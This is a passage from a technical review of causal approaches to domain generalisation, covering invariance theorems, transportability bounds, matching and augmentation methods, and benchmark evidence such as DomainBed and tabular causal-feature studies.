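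Two other kinds of agreement do meet the theorem's condition. The first requires a classifier's positive predictions to be correct at the same rate in every domain, and the same must hold for its negative predictions. The second is calibration in every source, so that 70% of cases with a predicted probability of 0.7 are positive in each source. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that any representation with sufficiency invariance can be turned into a predicted probability that is calibrated in every source and keeps all the representation's information about the label, so a search for invariant representations could be limited to single numbers between 0 and 1. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim have not tested whether training for equal rates works in practice.

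### How the two assumptions can fail

Causal mechanistic stability fails when all training domains share a practice that the target domain lacks. For example, nurses in all eleven clinics use a brighter flash when they suspect disease. The theorem implies that the flash's reflection will predict disease equally well in a twelfth clinic, but it won't if the nurses there use the same flash for everybody. The error comes from assuming stability, and data from the eleven clinics cannot reveal it.

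The original version of the sum example is a counterexample to r-faithfulness. In the first source, every combination of inputs is equally likely, and in the second, a combination's probability depends only on how many inputs are on. So in both sources, when the sum is 1, each input is equally likely to be the one that is on. With the probabilities in the table above, both sources have a score of 0.55. Nothing in the diagram requires this agreement, and a target with the same mix as domain 1 in the table would have a score of 0.76.

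This agreement comes from the symmetry of the two distributions, and most changes to them would break it. The earlier combination of brightness and blur is more worrying. It predicted the diagnosis equally well in both training clinics but failed in the new one. Only r-faithfulness fails in that example; causal mechanistic stability holds, since both mechanisms already varied between the training clinics.

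Changing the numbers slightly would not restore the condition, because different weights would then produce the same kind of agreement. The condition covers every possible representation, so it fails if even one tuned combination agrees by accident. The theorem is therefore least reassuring when a team trains a network to find an invariant feature and has few training domains, because such combinations are then easy to find.

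### A stable prediction is not an effect

The theorem concerns E[Y | Z] and gives no information about the size of P(Y | do(Z)). Suppose every hospital were like domain 2 of Example A, where the sleeping pills have no effect. The high risk of lung disease among patients who take the pills would carry over perfectly to any new hospital of the same kind, but anyone who read it as an effect of the pills would be wrong in every hospital.

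Under the two assumptions, agreement between sources follows from the diagram. If Z is a set of recorded variables, the d-separation result for sufficiency invariance then implies that setting all of Z has the same effect in every domain, whatever that effect is. This does not extend to a Z that combines inputs, such as total cholesterol, because different changes to the inputs can produce the same value of Z. The converse fails in Example B, where the two hospitals share the effect but not the score.

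### Bounds on the error in the target

A representation that is not transportable may still be good enough. In the sum example, a classifier that predicts 1 whenever the sum is 1 will be wrong in 10% to 80% of those cases. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) computes limits of this kind from source data and a selection diagram by looking for the highest error a given classifier could have in any target domain compatible with both.

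Hidden causes are difficult to model because they could take any form. For variables with finitely many values, a canonical model avoids this problem by describing only how each variable responds to its direct causes. For instance, a binary Y with one binary cause can respond in only four ways. A finite table of probabilities for these response types then describes each domain.

The computation searches over the tables for all domains at once, subject to two constraints. The source tables must reproduce the source data, and two domains must have the same distribution of response types for any variable whose mechanism they share. The highest error it finds is a tight bound, meaning that some permitted target has that error.

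Such tables soon become too large, so Jalaldoust and colleagues also use neural causal models, with one small network for each variable. Domains that share a variable's mechanism also share the weights of its network. Training fits the source networks to the data and adjusts the unconstrained target networks to make the classifier fail as often as possible. Before training, they estimate any part of the target distribution that transports directly, and they keep it fixed.

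One of their simulations has ten binary causes. Y says whether an odd number of them are on, except that a hidden coin reverses the answer 20% of the time. A variable W records the coin, almost perfectly in the sources and uselessly in the target. Finally, an effect V equals Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms of the causes and of W differ between domains. The table gives the error of three predictors:

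| Predictor uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| the causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| the causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| V only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The predictor that uses an effect of the label is again much better in the target domain than the one that uses only the label's causes. The simulation's equations imply 2% instead of 4% in the first row and about 5% throughout the last row, but this doesn't change the ranking.

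The neural search estimated a worst-case error of 90% for the first predictor and about 5% for V. Both figures seem too low. If W always recorded the opposite of the coin, the first predictor would be wrong every time. If an odd number of causes were almost always on and W copied the coin exactly, W would nearly always differ from Y, and V would be wrong in almost 10% of cases. V still does better than the causes alone. A gradient search can stop before it reaches the worst domain, so the error it returns is not a guaranteed upper limit.

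Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the search to train classifiers, a procedure they call causal robust optimisation (CRO). An adversary finds a target domain where the current classifier performs badly and generates data from it. The classifier is then retrained to minimise its highest error over all the domains found so far. These two steps repeat until the adversary can no longer raise the error much.

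On coloured digits, the first adversarial domain linked green to one label, so the retrained classifier relied on colour. The next domain reversed the link. After training on both, the classifier ignored colour and used shape. This gave CRO a worst-case error of about 25%, the same as for a classifier trained on grey images. The worst-case error was 95% for ordinary training, 65% for IRM, and 90% for group DRO, which minimises the highest error among the training groups. Jalaldoust and colleagues caution that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because only CRO was given the diagram, which shows that the colouring might change.

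### Representation transplants

To apply CRO to a pretrained network, *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* searches for bad target domains by editing the network's features. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim write the prediction in domain d as

P_d(Y = 1 | x) = Σ_u P_d(u | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, u)

where U is a hidden cause of both the input and the label and, as before, only the first factor depends on the domain. Data reveal the left side but not the two factors, and different ways of splitting it imply different predictions for the target.

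They assume that both factors are simple functions of the network's features z. For domain d, a matrix A_d turns z into scores for the possible values of U, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A second matrix D, which all domains share, gives the probability of the label for each value of U. A transplant moves features from domain d to domain d′:

T(z) = z + L(A_dᵀ − A_d′ᵀ)z,  with A_dᵀL = I for every d, and DᵀL = 0

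The conditions on L ensure that the transplanted features imply the same beliefs about U in domain d′ as the original features did in domain d, and that all of D's inputs stay unchanged.

In a simplified version with three features, suppose the evidence about U is z₁ in clinic 1 and z₁ + z₂ in clinic 2, and that D depends only on z₃. Then L = (1, 0, 0) satisfies the conditions, and the transplant subtracts z₂ from z₁, which turns (2, 3, 5) into (−1, 3, 5). The evidence about U in clinic 2 is now −1 + 3 = 2, the same as in clinic 1 before the transplant, and z₃ is still 5.

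The adversary chooses the matrices for an imagined target, subject to fitting the source data. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the resulting classifier has the lowest possible worst-case loss over the targets their assumptions allow. One of these assumptions, closure, is that every transplanted vector could come from a real input in the other domain. Training can encourage closure between sources, but checking it for a target requires inputs from that target.

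If closure holds only approximately, with transplants up to a distance ε from real features, the worst-case loss rises by at most (K/δ)ε, where K limits how fast the head's output can change and the predicted probabilities stay between δ and 1 − δ. With K = 1 and δ = 0.05, a distance of 0.01 can add up to 0.2 to the cross-entropy, which is substantial compared with the 0.69 from guessing at random.

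The large gain on coloured digits with reversed colours did not extend to more realistic images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over held-out domains for PACS and for OfficeHome, a benchmark with 65 kinds of object in four styles. The settings for all methods were chosen using source data only.

| | Reversed colours | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.0 | 85.5 | 66.5 |
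| IRM | 10.2 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| DANN | 10.0 | 83.6 | 65.9 |
| MMD | 9.9 | 84.6 | 66.3 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 86.2 | 68.7 |
| Transplants with CRO | 76.0 | 84.6 | 69.3 |

On PACS, transplants did slightly worse than ordinary training. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that artistic style in PACS partly changes how the label depends on the image, which would violate the assumption of a shared second factor. On OfficeHome, transplants beat CORAL by a margin about as large as the uncertainty in the figures.

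The theory also does not fully explain the success on coloured digits. The analyst chooses r, the number of values allowed for U. With 128 features, the error under reversed colours stayed near 23% for every r up to 113, then rose to about 90% at r = 128. According to the paper, an exact L for two sources and a target requires at least 4r features, which limits r to 32, so most of the range in which the method worked did not meet the theorem's conditions.

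A further experiment tested whether all the assumptions can hold at once in a real network. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 680 moral dilemmas while role-playing people with 27 different sets of values. Three simulated populations differed only in how common each set was. Predictions built from the two factors were as accurate as ordinary logistic regression in one population, at 80.9%, and about five percentage points less accurate in the other two. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim stress that they designed these data to satisfy the assumptions, so the results are not evidence that PACS or other real data satisfy them.

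## What data can show that interventions agree across domains?

Labelled data from several domains can show that a prediction is stable across them, but inferring the effect of an intervention from that stability requires assumptions. Richer data can replace some of those assumptions. For example, photographs of the same eye taken at two clinics show how a feature changes with the clinic, and an experiment shows the effect of setting a variable.

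### Several observational domains

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that Y has the same distribution given its direct causes in every domain, as long as no domain changes the way Y arises. They therefore search for sets of variables with this property. For linear models, the method has three steps:

1. For every subset of the recorded variables, regress Y on that subset in each domain.
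2. Reject the subset if the coefficients or the residual variance differ significantly between domains.
3. Report the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

Suppose Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. The variance of X₁ is 1 in domain 1 and 4 in domain 2.

| Subset | Best prediction and residual variance, domain 1 | The same, domain 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
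| none | 0; 2 | 0; 5 | reject |
| X₂ | 0.67X₂; 0.67 | 0.83X₂; 0.83 | reject |
| X₁ | X₁; 1 | X₁; 1 | keep |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂; 0.5 | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂; 0.5 | keep |

X₂ is an effect of Y, yet it belongs to a stable subset. Only X₁ belongs to both stable subsets, so the method returns X₁ alone.

If each test has error level α, then with probability at least 1 − α every variable reported is a direct cause. This is because the set of true causes passes its test with at least that probability, and whenever it passes, it contains every variable reported. This result does not depend on faithfulness or on knowing what differs between the domains. Small samples also do less harm here than in feature matching. They weaken the test, so it keeps too many subsets and fewer causes are reported. In feature matching, a weak domain classifier makes features look matched when they are not.

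The drawback is that the method often returns an empty list. This happens with a single domain, because the empty subset is trivially stable. It also happens in Examples A and B, because the overall rate of lung disease is the same in both hospitals.

The link to causes requires that the mechanism of Y be the same in every domain. Peters and colleagues also mostly exclude hidden variables that influence Y. Suppose 70% of patients in the second hospital of Example A had the hidden condition, instead of half. The disease rate there would be 62%, against 50% in the first hospital, but P(Y | Z) would still match. Given enough data, the method would reject the empty subset and report the pills as a cause, although they do nothing in the second hospital.

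### How many domains are enough?

Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, ask how many training domains it takes before an observed invariance will hold in most new ones. They assume a linear model in which the mechanism of Y never changes, and they draw both training and test domains at random from one distribution over interventions. Each representation then divides the possible interventions into those under which it is approximately invariant and those under which it is not. That turns the question into a standard one in learning theory, where the number of examples needed depends on how complicated such divisions can be. For n variables, the number of training domains needed is at most of the order of

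(n⁴ + log(1/δ)) / δ′

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training domains, a new domain then has a probability of at most δ′ of breaking an invariance that held in all of them. If the interventions only fix the values of k particular variables, k⁴ replaces n⁴.

No faithfulness assumption is necessary, because a coincidence that appears in every randomly drawn training domain will probably appear in the next one too. But the guarantee allows rare exceptions. In a variant of one of the paper's examples, 21 variables form a chain, and the last one produces the label. The first variable always equals 1. In each domain, every later variable either copies its predecessor or is set to 0, with equal probability. The first variable affects the label only if all twenty others copy, which happens in about one domain in a million. A team that never sees such a domain will conclude that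 the first variable is irrelevant, which is true in almost every domain.

The bound also requires far more interventions than benchmarks offer. With ten variables and δ′ = 0.05, n⁴/δ′ is 200,000, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The paper's simulation suggests that far fewer may be enough in practice. With 3 to 20 training interventions on a small model, most of the approximately invariant sets of variables stayed approximately invariant in most of 100 new interventions. They were less reliably invariant when the new interventions came from a different distribution.

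Nurses in all eleven clinics use the camera flash when they suspect disease. If the clinics had been chosen at random, this would be evidence that the habit is widespread, because if half of all clinics lacked it, the chance that all eleven had it would be 1 in 2,048. But eleven clinics in one country are not a random sample of the world's clinics, so the bound gives no guarantee for a clinic elsewhere.

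### The same object in several domains

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, compare individual inputs instead of distributions. In their motivating example, class-conditional matching fails. A stable quantity c determines the label, which is 1 when c is at least 0. The network observes x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where a depends on the domain.

| | a | c when Y = 1 | c when Y = 0 | x₁ when Y = 1 | x₁ when Y = 0 |
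|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training domain 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test domain | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All the distributions are uniform. The feature x₁ satisfies class-conditional invariance in training, and a cut-off at 1.5 classifies every training example correctly. In the test domain, the same cut-off correctly classifies only a quarter of the cases with Y = 1, and accuracy falls to 62.5%. The feature x₁ − x₂ recovers c and classifies every example correctly in all domains, but class-conditional matching would rule it out because the distribution of c within each class differs between the training domains.

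Now suppose the team can observe the same object, with the same c, in both training domains. Its value of x₁ differs by 1 between them, while x₁ − x₂ stays the same. Mahajan and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the average distance between the features of such pairs:

minimise over h and g:  Σ_d R_d(g ∘ h) + λ · Σ_pairs dist(h(x), h(x′))

where x and x′ show the same object in different domains. Pairs also resolve the ambiguity in Fawkes and Evans's example, where switching the light changes a binary feature either for every eye or for none, although the data look identical. With two photographs of each eye, one in each light, the average distance would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

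Mahajan and colleagues' theorem covers a causal model in which an object's causal features determine its label, apart from noise, and the domain affects only other features. The causal features then satisfy the zero-distance condition. If the data are unlimited and the object and the domain never completely determine a feature that the domain affects, the true classifier minimises the penalised loss for some value of λ. They also prove that the causal features cannot be identified from the data, even when the team knows which images show the same object. Several choices of causal features fit the same data, including data from interventions on the domain.

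The images in each pair must share whatever matters for the label. If a patient's retinopathy gets worse between two visits, the penalty trains the network to ignore the new damage. The images must also differ in the relevant nuisance factors. If nurses in two clinics used the brighter flash for the same patients, photographing each eye in both clinics would not reveal that the flash's reflection is a nuisance factor.

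When the matching pairs of images are unknown, Mahajan and colleagues learn them. Their method starts with random pairs from the same class, trains features that place paired images closer together than images of different classes, and regularly re-pairs each image with its nearest neighbour of the same class in another domain. A second network then trains with the penalty on the final pairs. In the table, each domain is a rotation of the same handwritten digits, the test domains are 0° and 90°, and accuracy is in per cent.

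| Training angles | Ordinary training | Random pairs of the same class | Learned pairs | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| 30°, 45° | 59.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |

True pairs help most when there are few training domains, which is when comparing distributions provides the least information. Only 29% of the learned pairs were true. Learned pairs are also weaker evidence in principle, because the network selects them using the same features they are supposed to test.

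### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

A team that cannot photograph the same eye twice can alter the photograph it has. Wang and Veitch work out when such data augmentation is as good as changing the nuisance factor N itself. They call a transformation t label-preserving if its result is always a photograph that some other value of the nuisance factor would have produced:

t(X(n)) = X(n′) for some n′

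Suppose the transformations are all label-preserving and together produce the photograph for every possible value of N. If training also requires h(X) = h(t(X)) for every transformation, it recovers the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest risk on the original data. The requirement is then the definition of counterfactual invariance, so the result holds for all three of Wang and Veitch's families of causal graphs. A team that only adds the altered photographs to the training data, without this requirement, also needs the rest of the photograph to carry no more information about the label once X⊥ (the part of the photograph that N does not affect) and N are known.

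Real sets of transformations can fail by changing too much or too little. Wang and Veitch note that altering a bird's colour can turn it into a different species. In the earlier example with two nuisance factors, a team might vary the brightness of every photograph but forget to vary the blur. The network could then still use blur, which on its own gives the correct diagnosis for 84% and 99.9% of patients in the two training clinics and 16% in the new one. Wang and Veitch also cite evidence that deep networks can memorise the transformations they train on and fail on others.

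A complete set requires a list of the nuisance factors, and usually nobody has one. In an experiment on chest X-rays, Mahajan and colleagues shifted the images of healthy patients downwards in the training hospitals but not in the test hospital. They then trained with pairs of original and augmented images along with learned pairs. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy from 55.1% to 64.3% on one test collection and from 53.4% to 57.6% on another, but accuracy fell from 60.9% to 60.6% on the third.

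### Interventions on the factors behind the input

Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying factors, such as the positions of objects in an image. Without further information, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) prove how much of this ambiguity interventions remove. In their model, the input X is a function of factors F₁ to F_d. They train an encoder that maps X to Z and a decoder that rebuilds X from Z.

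| Data | How the factors produce the input | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | polynomial | any invertible linear mixture of the factors, plus a shift |
| Observations, and one dataset per factor in which that factor is fixed | polynomial | the order, scale and zero point of the factors |
| Observations, and many such datasets per factor, each with a different fixed value | any smooth invertible function | the order of the factors and an invertible rescaling of each, approximately |

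The polynomial function must also be one-to-one, and the factors must vary in every direction. In the first row, the encoder can only mix the factors linearly because the degree is limited. If X is quadratic in F and the decoder is quadratic in Z, a Z that was quadratic in F would produce terms of degree four, which X does not contain.

To see why the second row holds, let Z₁ = aF₁ + bF₂ + c, and suppose someone fixes F₁ in one dataset while F₂ still varies. If training requires Z₁ to be constant in that dataset, b must be 0, so Z₁ depends only on F₁. The team does not need to know which factor was fixed or at what value.

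Ahuja and colleagues measured success by the average correlation between the true factors and the learned coordinates. With polynomial functions and one intervention per factor, the correlation was 95% to 100% in all twelve settings, up from 60% to 80% before they used the interventional constraint. On images of two balls, which a polynomial function does not generate, one intervention per coordinate gave a correlation of only 33% to 43%. Five interventions per coordinate gave 77% to 88%, and nine gave about the same.

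These theorems concern which factor each coordinate measures, not the factor's effect on a label. Ahuja and colleagues' definition of interventional data even includes a subset of ordinary observations in which one factor happens to be fixed, such as all images with the same background colour. In the sleeping-pill examples, the records of patients who take pills would qualify. Those records can help an encoder isolate the variable "takes pills", but they do not show what effect the pills have.

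Yao, Rancati and colleagues, in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, confirm this with a deliberately meaningless intervention. Three factors form a chain, F₁ → F₂ → F₃. In the second dataset, they replaced F₂ with new random values but let F₃ depend on the old ones, which no real intervention on F₂ would do. They then trained an encoder to rebuild the input while using MMD to match the distribution of two coordinates across the datasets. These coordinates explained 86% of the variance in F₁, 87% in F₃ and only 7% in F₂.

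Feature matching can therefore isolate the factors whose distributions are stable if the encoder keeps all the information about them and if every feature that also depends on an unstable factor has a different distribution in the two datasets. The combination of brightness and blur that looked stable in both training clinics violates the second condition. Yao and colleagues show that 30 earlier identification results are special cases of their general theorem, which requires known invariances but doesn't require them to be causal. Recovering the graph between the factors requires causal assumptions as well.

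*Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to CLIP, which represents images and their descriptions in one feature space. On VLCS, a benchmark of four photograph collections, CLIP's accuracy without extra training averaged 82.4% and ranged from 70.1% to 99.9%. Training a linear classifier on three collections and testing it on the fourth lowered the average to 78.7%. Song and colleagues use unlabelled interventional data to find factors that the domain does not affect, then predict from those factors alone. They report that this significantly improves CLIP's accuracy in new domains.

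The VLCS figures are weak evidence that CLIP relies on unstable factors, since some collections may be harder to classify. The paper's formula for predicting in a new domain assumes that, given all the factors, the label has the same distribution in every domain. But in its graph of how images arise, the domain and the label both affect the unstable factors, so conditioning on those factors can make the label depend on the domain, as conditioning on aspirin use did in the lung-cancer example. Predicting from the stable factors alone avoids this problem.

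### Can subsampling replace an intervention?

Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, propose to emulate a perfect intervention using observations from a single domain. They first train an ordinary network and assume that it has learned a spurious feature. They then select training examples so that both labels are equally common within each predicted class,

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1) = 1/2

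and train a second network on the selected examples. Suppose that a digit's colour agrees with its label 90% of the time and its shape 75% of the time. The first network follows colour. In the selected examples colour no longer predicts the label, but shape still agrees with it 75% of the time, so the second network learns shape.

This procedure gets its causal information from the assumption about the first network. If that network had learned shape, the same selection would remove the relation between shape and label, and the second network would have to rely on colour. Li and Xie's results on coloured digits fit this account. Their method reached 57.9% accuracy in the domain where colour reverses, compared with 44.5% for the next best method and 10.0% for ordinary training. In another test, colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training domain and 10% of the other, so it would be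 little help to an ordinary network in predicting the label. Their method reached only 27.0% in that test, compared with 49.9% for ordinary training.

Li and Xie accept that their assumptions fail in such cases, but they attribute the low accuracy to lost examples and expect more training to help. That explanation is unlikely, because 27% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network that had learned the weak reversed relation between colour and label in the selected examples would be right only 10% of the time in this test domain.

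The theorem has a related problem. Its proof starts from the claim that the best classifier in any domain has an error rate equal to the label noise and makes the same decisions as a classifier based on the true feature. This claim fails on the coloured digits, where the label noise is 25% but classifying by colour alone gives error rates of only 10% and 20% in two of the domains. Where the claim does hold, a first network that relies on the spurious feature makes the same decisions throughout training as one that relies on the true feature. Selection then also removes the true feature's relation to the label, so the second network cannot learn that relation.

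Li and Xie suggest testing the assumption with labelled data from a second domain, and treating the learned feature as spurious if P(Y | Ŷ) differs between the domains. The method then needs two domains instead of one, and label shift can mislead the test. In the first section's example, where one clinic has more disease than the other, the test would reject a sound lesion detector, and the selection would stop the second network from using it. The method reached 64.8% accuracy on photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds. The paper describes it as consistently better than the alternatives, but its table gives 68.6% for one of them.

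### Running the experiment in each domain

The most direct evidence comes from performing the same intervention in every available domain and comparing the results. If both hospitals in Example A gave the pills to randomly chosen patients, about 19 in each would be enough for the gap between their disease rates (80% and 50%) to equal two standard errors. Ordinary records would not reveal this gap, however many were collected. The experiment covers only the hospitals that take part, and extending its result to another hospital requires an assumption about what the hospitals share, such as a selection diagram or random sampling.

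| Data | What they can establish | What the team must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Several observational domains | some direct causes of Y, with a known error rate | no domain changes how Y arises; no hidden confounding of Y |
| Many randomly drawn domains | an observed invariance will hold in most new domains | the new domain comes from the same distribution; the model is linear |
| The same object in several domains | how a feature responds to the change of domain, input by input | the pairs share everything that matters for the label and differ in the relevant nuisance factors |
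| Augmented inputs | whether a feature responds to the simulated changes | the changes leave the label's features alone and cover every value of the nuisance factor |
| Interventions on underlying factors | which factor each coordinate measures, up to order and scale | how the factors produce the input; the effect on Y remains open |
| Examples selected using a first network's predictions | a second network that does not rely on the first one's feature | the first network's feature was spurious |
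| The same experiment on the feature in each domain | whether the effects on Y agree in those domains | the intervention is unambiguous; a new domain shares the relevant mechanisms |

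## Do causally chosen features predict better in new domains?

On most public benchmarks, causally chosen features do not predict better in new domains. Methods designed to find invariant or causal features rarely do much better than ordinary training on pooled data, and on tabular data, models restricted to likely causes do worse than models that use every feature. Researchers disagree about whether these benchmarks contain the kind of shift under which causal features should still predict well.

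### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed test suite in 2020 because earlier papers had compared methods under different conditions. They ran nine algorithms, including DANN, C-DANN, CORAL, MMD and IRM, on seven image datasets, holding out one domain at a time. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

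Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways to choose an algorithm's settings: by accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, by accuracy on each training domain in turn after training on the others, and by accuracy on the test domain. They reject the last as a benchmark because it uses the test domain, and they argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

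Ordinary training beat the best published results they found, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on OfficeHome. Part of that lead probably came from the network, since they used ResNet-50 and most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18. Comparisons within DomainBed are fairer, and there no method was consistently better than ordinary training. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists the DomainBed accuracies for PACS by test domain, in per cent:

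| | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 80.8 | 97.2 | 79.3 | 85.5 |
| CORAL | 88.3 | 80.0 | 97.5 | 78.8 | 86.2 |
| MMD | 86.1 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 76.5 | 84.6 |
| DANN | 86.4 | 77.4 | 97.3 | 73.5 | 83.7 |
| IRM | 84.8 | 76.4 | 96.7 | 76.1 | 83.5 |
| C-DANN | 84.6 | 75.5 | 96.8 | 73.5 | 82.6 |

Matching often helped on paintings, but none of the five methods beat ordinary training on cartoons or sketches.

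WILDS is a collection of ten datasets from real applications, such as medical imaging, satellite images and code completion. *WILDS* (2020) explains that its creators chose datasets on which ordinary training lost a lot of accuracy in new domains, and left out real shifts that did little harm. This should have favoured specialised methods. Yet *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most methods on the public leaderboard, including CORAL, IRM and group DRO, did about as well as ordinary training. (The paper's own method improved on ordinary training on almost all the datasets it tested.)

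### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Recent results are mixed, and some large gains have shrunk when other researchers repeated the experiments. IB-ERM is ordinary training with an added penalty on the information in the representation. Its published accuracy on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, is 56.4%, compared with DomainBed's 46.1% for ordinary training. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods, IB-ERM reached 50.3% and ordinary training 49.0%, so the lead fell from 10.3 points to 1.3. On OfficeHome, IB-ERM did 1.5 points worse than ordinary training. The two TerraIncognita figures for ordinary training differ by 2.9 points, which is more than many of the improvements that papers report.

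Other gains look more substantial. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) presents a method that learns by comparing images and connecting their representations across domains. The method beat ordinary training by 5.9 points on TerraIncognita, 3.5 on DomainNet and 2.7 on VLCS, but it beat the best competing method by only 0.4 to 0.8 points. Cheng and Li's segment selection also beat ordinary training on PACS, but the experiment had no control to isolate the contribution of its causal scores.

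Large pretrained models leave less room for improvement. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests a method that, in contrast to feature matching, gives the classifier information about the domain, such as the text "a pencil sketch". With features from the CLIP and DINO families of image models, this method usually beat ordinary pooled training on PACS, but the largest models gained little or nothing. One configuration averaged 98.6% accuracy.

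Web training data probably includes many sketches, so such scores do not show that a model trained on it can handle an unseen domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tests this by training CLIP on 57 million natural images, after using a classifier to filter out drawings, paintings and other renditions. This version did much worse on renditions, so CLIP's usual success on them depends on training on such images.

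### Causes against all features in tabular data

Images do not come with a list of causes to select from, but tables do. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features of each task into groups:

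- Causal: the feature almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- Arguably causal: all the causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them.
- Anti-causal: the label almost certainly affects the feature, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.

For diabetes, the domains are racial groups. Education and former smoking are causal features. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure is anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

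They trained tree ensembles, neural networks and specialised methods on each group of features, choosing settings by accuracy in the training domains. The main results come from 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, using every feature gave the best accuracy, within statistical error, both inside and outside the training domains. Accuracy did not drop less in new domains with causal features than with the full set, and in seven tasks it dropped significantly more. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

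Nastl and Hardt could run IRM and other causal methods on eight tasks, where they never improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes did not help much either. Invariant causal prediction, which intersects stable subsets, found a cause in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm selected, as a cause of unemployment, the number of weeks a person had worked, which is more plausibly an effect.

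To check their conclusions, Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of features for each task. Subsets significantly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests, which is clearly a cause of the answer.

This is strong evidence against selecting only well-established causes in data like these, but it does not test the theory in conditions where its assumptions hold. The theory concerns the complete set of direct causes, whereas the conservative selection for hospital mortality kept 5 of 7,491 features. In seven tasks, models trained on the causal features mostly predicted the more common label, so those features carried too little information to be useful, even if their relationship to the label was stable across domains. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not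 contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. They say that proponents of causal methods should be the ones to find real datasets where the methods succeed.

### Hidden causes and stable non-causal features

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden confounders whose distribution varies between domains. They argue that recording more features helps because some of those features carry information about the confounders.

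A small example shows how this works. Suppose a hidden quantity U is 0 throughout domain 1 and 10 throughout domain 2, with

X = U + noise,  Y = X − 2U

where the noise has variance 1. Within each domain, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But the average of X rises from 0 to 10 between the domains while the average of Y falls from 0 to −10, so a line fitted to the pooled data has a slope of about −0.92. Reddy and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a simulation, for IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO as well as for ordinary regression. A feature that records U would solve the problem, even if it had no effect on Y.

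The slides for a later version, *When Shifts Happen*, give accuracies for Nastl and Hardt's feature groups. Each cell shows the percentage accuracy in the training domains, then in new domains.

| | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (a tree ensemble) | 81.2, 69.9 | 84.8, 76.7 | 85.2, 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5, 69.7 | 81.9, 73.8 | 83.6, 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9, 69.6 | 83.8, 73.5 | 78.4, 72.3 |
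| IRM | 67.9, 61.2 | 68.2, 63.0 | 71.2, 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 54.4, 56.6 | 62.3, 63.5 | 59.7, 63.1 |

In new domains, the strict causal selection predicts worst for every method. The inclusive causal selection predicts slightly better than all features for three of the five methods, so the case for using all features is weaker than the case against using only the features certain to be causes.

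*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as place of birth in predicting income, were among those whose relation to the label changed most between domains. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal classifications are wrong or that there are hidden confounders. Another possible explanation is that other causes of the label became more or less common, which can change the label's relation to any one cause.

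They also simulated a label

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise

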